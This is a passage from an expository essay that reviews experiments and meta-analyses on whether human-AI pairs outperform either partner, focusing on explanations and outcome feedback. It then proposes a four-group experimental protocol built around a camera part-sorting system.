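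*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* describes one of the most careful of these experiments, with 1,626 participants. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to people's because a pair is unlikely to beat its better partner when one is much more accurate than the other. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, which came from a law-school entrance test. Participants learned the right answer immediately after each case.

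On beer reviews, people got 82% right working alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of that answer. Although the last two scores were close, the explanations changed how people relied on the AI, as in the camera example. Explanations helped people when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they made people do worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

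*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared the human-AI pair with the person alone (human augmentation) and with the better of the two partners alone (human-AI synergy). Both comparisons used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The average was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. At that synergy value, if the better partner scored 80 alone and the spread was 10 points, the pair would score about 78. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between experiments.

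Most of those AI systems are now old, but the pattern holds for newer ones. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse experiments involving generative AI, and their latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of these experiments couldn't show whether there was synergy.

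In the newer data, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. For example, a person might score 70 alone, the AI 90 and the pair 80. If explanations lead the person to accept more of the AI's answers, the pair might then score 85. Augmentation rises from 10 points to 15, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone, and the person may have learned only to agree more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

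### What outcome feedback might change

A person who never finds out whether the AI was right can't learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected this could explain some of the disappointing results. They checked each experiment in the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis for outcome feedback. Only ten studies provided it, nearly always after every case. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

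Even with feedback, a person can learn little from thirty cases. The camera described earlier misread 10% of dry parts and 60% of oily ones. In 30 parts, six of them oily, it would make about six mistakes, three or four of them on oily parts. The pattern would be hard to find in so few mistakes, and without feedback the person might not know that the camera had made any.

Berger and colleagues divided the results by whether the experiments included explanations and feedback. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, the estimate was 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero or slightly negative. The estimated difference between these two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

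Explanations and feedback might plausibly work better together, because an explanation draws attention to a feature of the case and feedback shows whether that feature is a reason to trust the answer or to doubt it. For example, the camera system might explain that it recognised a part "by its shine". This sounds sensible, so a person who gets no feedback may accept the answer more readily. With feedback, they may notice that answers based on shine are usually wrong, because oil makes other parts shiny too.

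The evidence for this is correlational, however, because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, different participants or better-matched partners, and any of these could have produced the difference. Matching alone could do it. Imagine that feedback has no effect at all, and that synergy averages 0.2 when the partners are about equally good and −0.4 when they aren't. If the partners are well matched in 80% of experiments with feedback but only 15% of those without, the averages will be

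with feedback: 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × (−0.4) = 0.08

without feedback: 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × (−0.4) = −0.31.

Feedback would seem to turn negative synergy positive without having done anything.

These numbers are invented, but the actual studies raise the same concern. Only four of the ten studies with feedback included explanations. One of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, supplied 36 of the 98 results with feedback and used an AI deliberately matched to people's accuracy. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But adjusting for which partner was better doesn't fully account for how close the two were, and adjusting for one feature at a time can miss the combined effect of features that occur together.

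The same experiment also weakens the case for explanations in particular. All participants got feedback, and the researchers assigned explanations at random, so the experiment directly tests whether explanations help people who get feedback. They didn't help, at least when the AI already showed its confidence. The pairs with explanations showed synergy, which fits the estimate of 0.3, but the pairs without them showed just as much. Each participant saw only 50 reviews, including eight that the AI got wrong, so longer practice might have given a different result.

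Outside these 74 studies, some researchers have varied feedback directly. In 2024, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues varied how interpretable an AI's predictions were and whether people saw the outcomes. Feedback had a larger and more reliable effect on trust than interpretability did, but both had only modest effects on performance. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were assigned to real-time feedback or none and tested before, during and after they worked with an AI. The experiment was mainly about people's self-confidence. The field still lacks an experiment of this kind that continues for weeks, with an agent that also learns.

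### A protocol that crosses explanation with feedback

The following protocol is a proposal for such an experiment. People sort parts with the camera system, which keeps learning from their corrections. The researchers assign each person at random to one of four groups:

| | No outcome feedback | Right answer after each part |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's answer and confidence | Group A | Group B |
| Camera's answer, confidence and reason | Group C | Group D |

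All four groups should work for the same total time. Groups A and B will get through more parts because they have no explanations to read. This is a fair comparison, since reading explanations also takes time away from practice in a real workshop. The researchers should first check that the explanations are faithful to how the agent decides, because false explanations could make group D do badly.

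1. **Measure each partner alone.** The person and the camera system sort the same 100 parts separately, before the person has seen any advice. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration (2026)*, people similarly judged 100 images of cells before the researchers introduced the AI. The workshop's test should give no feedback, so that groups A and C don't get some by accident.
2. **Hold at least four joint sessions on different days.** Each group gets its assigned kind of help. The researchers save a copy of the camera's model after each session, and record how often the person accepts its right answers and its wrong ones.
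3. **Test a week later without help.** Nobody gets reasons or feedback. People predict the camera's answers on new parts, half of them oily, and then sort parts with it. Each person works once with the camera system they trained and once with a standard version that is the same for everyone, because otherwise a group might do better only because its cameras had improved more.
4. **Change the task and the partner.** The person gets a new kind of part, then a camera system that someone else has trained. The camera system they trained gets a newcomer.
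5. **Test each partner alone again.** The results show whether the person has become better at sorting and whether the saved models have kept the person's corrections.

When an agent keeps learning, researchers should compare each prediction about its behavior with what the saved copy actually does. At the end of the collaboration in the second rescue experiment, people drew the route they expected the robot to take through a muddy area. The right answer depended on whether the robot had learned to avoid mud, which could differ from one team to the next.

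Suppose that, a week later, the groups predict the camera's answers correctly 50% (A), 62% (B), 58% (C) and 80% (D) of the time. Without feedback, reasons add 8 points. With feedback they add 18. The extra benefit of having both is

(D − B) − (C − A) = 18 − 8 = 10 points.

This would support Berger and colleagues' idea that the two work better together. If groups B and D did equally well, feedback would have made the reasons unnecessary for this task. If group B also kept and reused what it had learned, and its cameras had kept the corrections, those pairs would have co-learned without being told any reasons. If only groups C and D learned anything that lasted, that would provide the evidence so far missing for the claim that explanation must come first.

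The researchers need about 125 participants across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that reasons help by half a standard deviation on average. They need about 500 to have the same chance of detecting an extra benefit of that size from combining reasons with feedback. They should choose the main measurement in advance, because if they run five independent tests and none of the effects is real, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Simulated partners can help find faults in the procedure cheaply, but as Mirsky and colleagues warn, they can't replace evidence from people about learning or trust.

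Researchers often can't withhold feedback in physical work. For example, someone waiting at the end of aisle 4 can see that the robot has come out of aisle 3. Researchers could instead vary how much feedback people get, such as by showing one group the time lost on each delivery and another group only the total time lost that day.

A workshop with four employees can't recruit 500 people, but it can run a smaller version of the experiment with its own staff. The owners choose 16 kinds of part and randomly assign four to each of the four combinations of reasons and feedback. Each employee works under all four conditions, and a week later the owners test the employees on every kind of part without help. What people learn about one part may carry over to another, which would make the conditions look more alike than they are. The owners can reduce this by choosing parts that the camera system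 gets wrong for different reasons.
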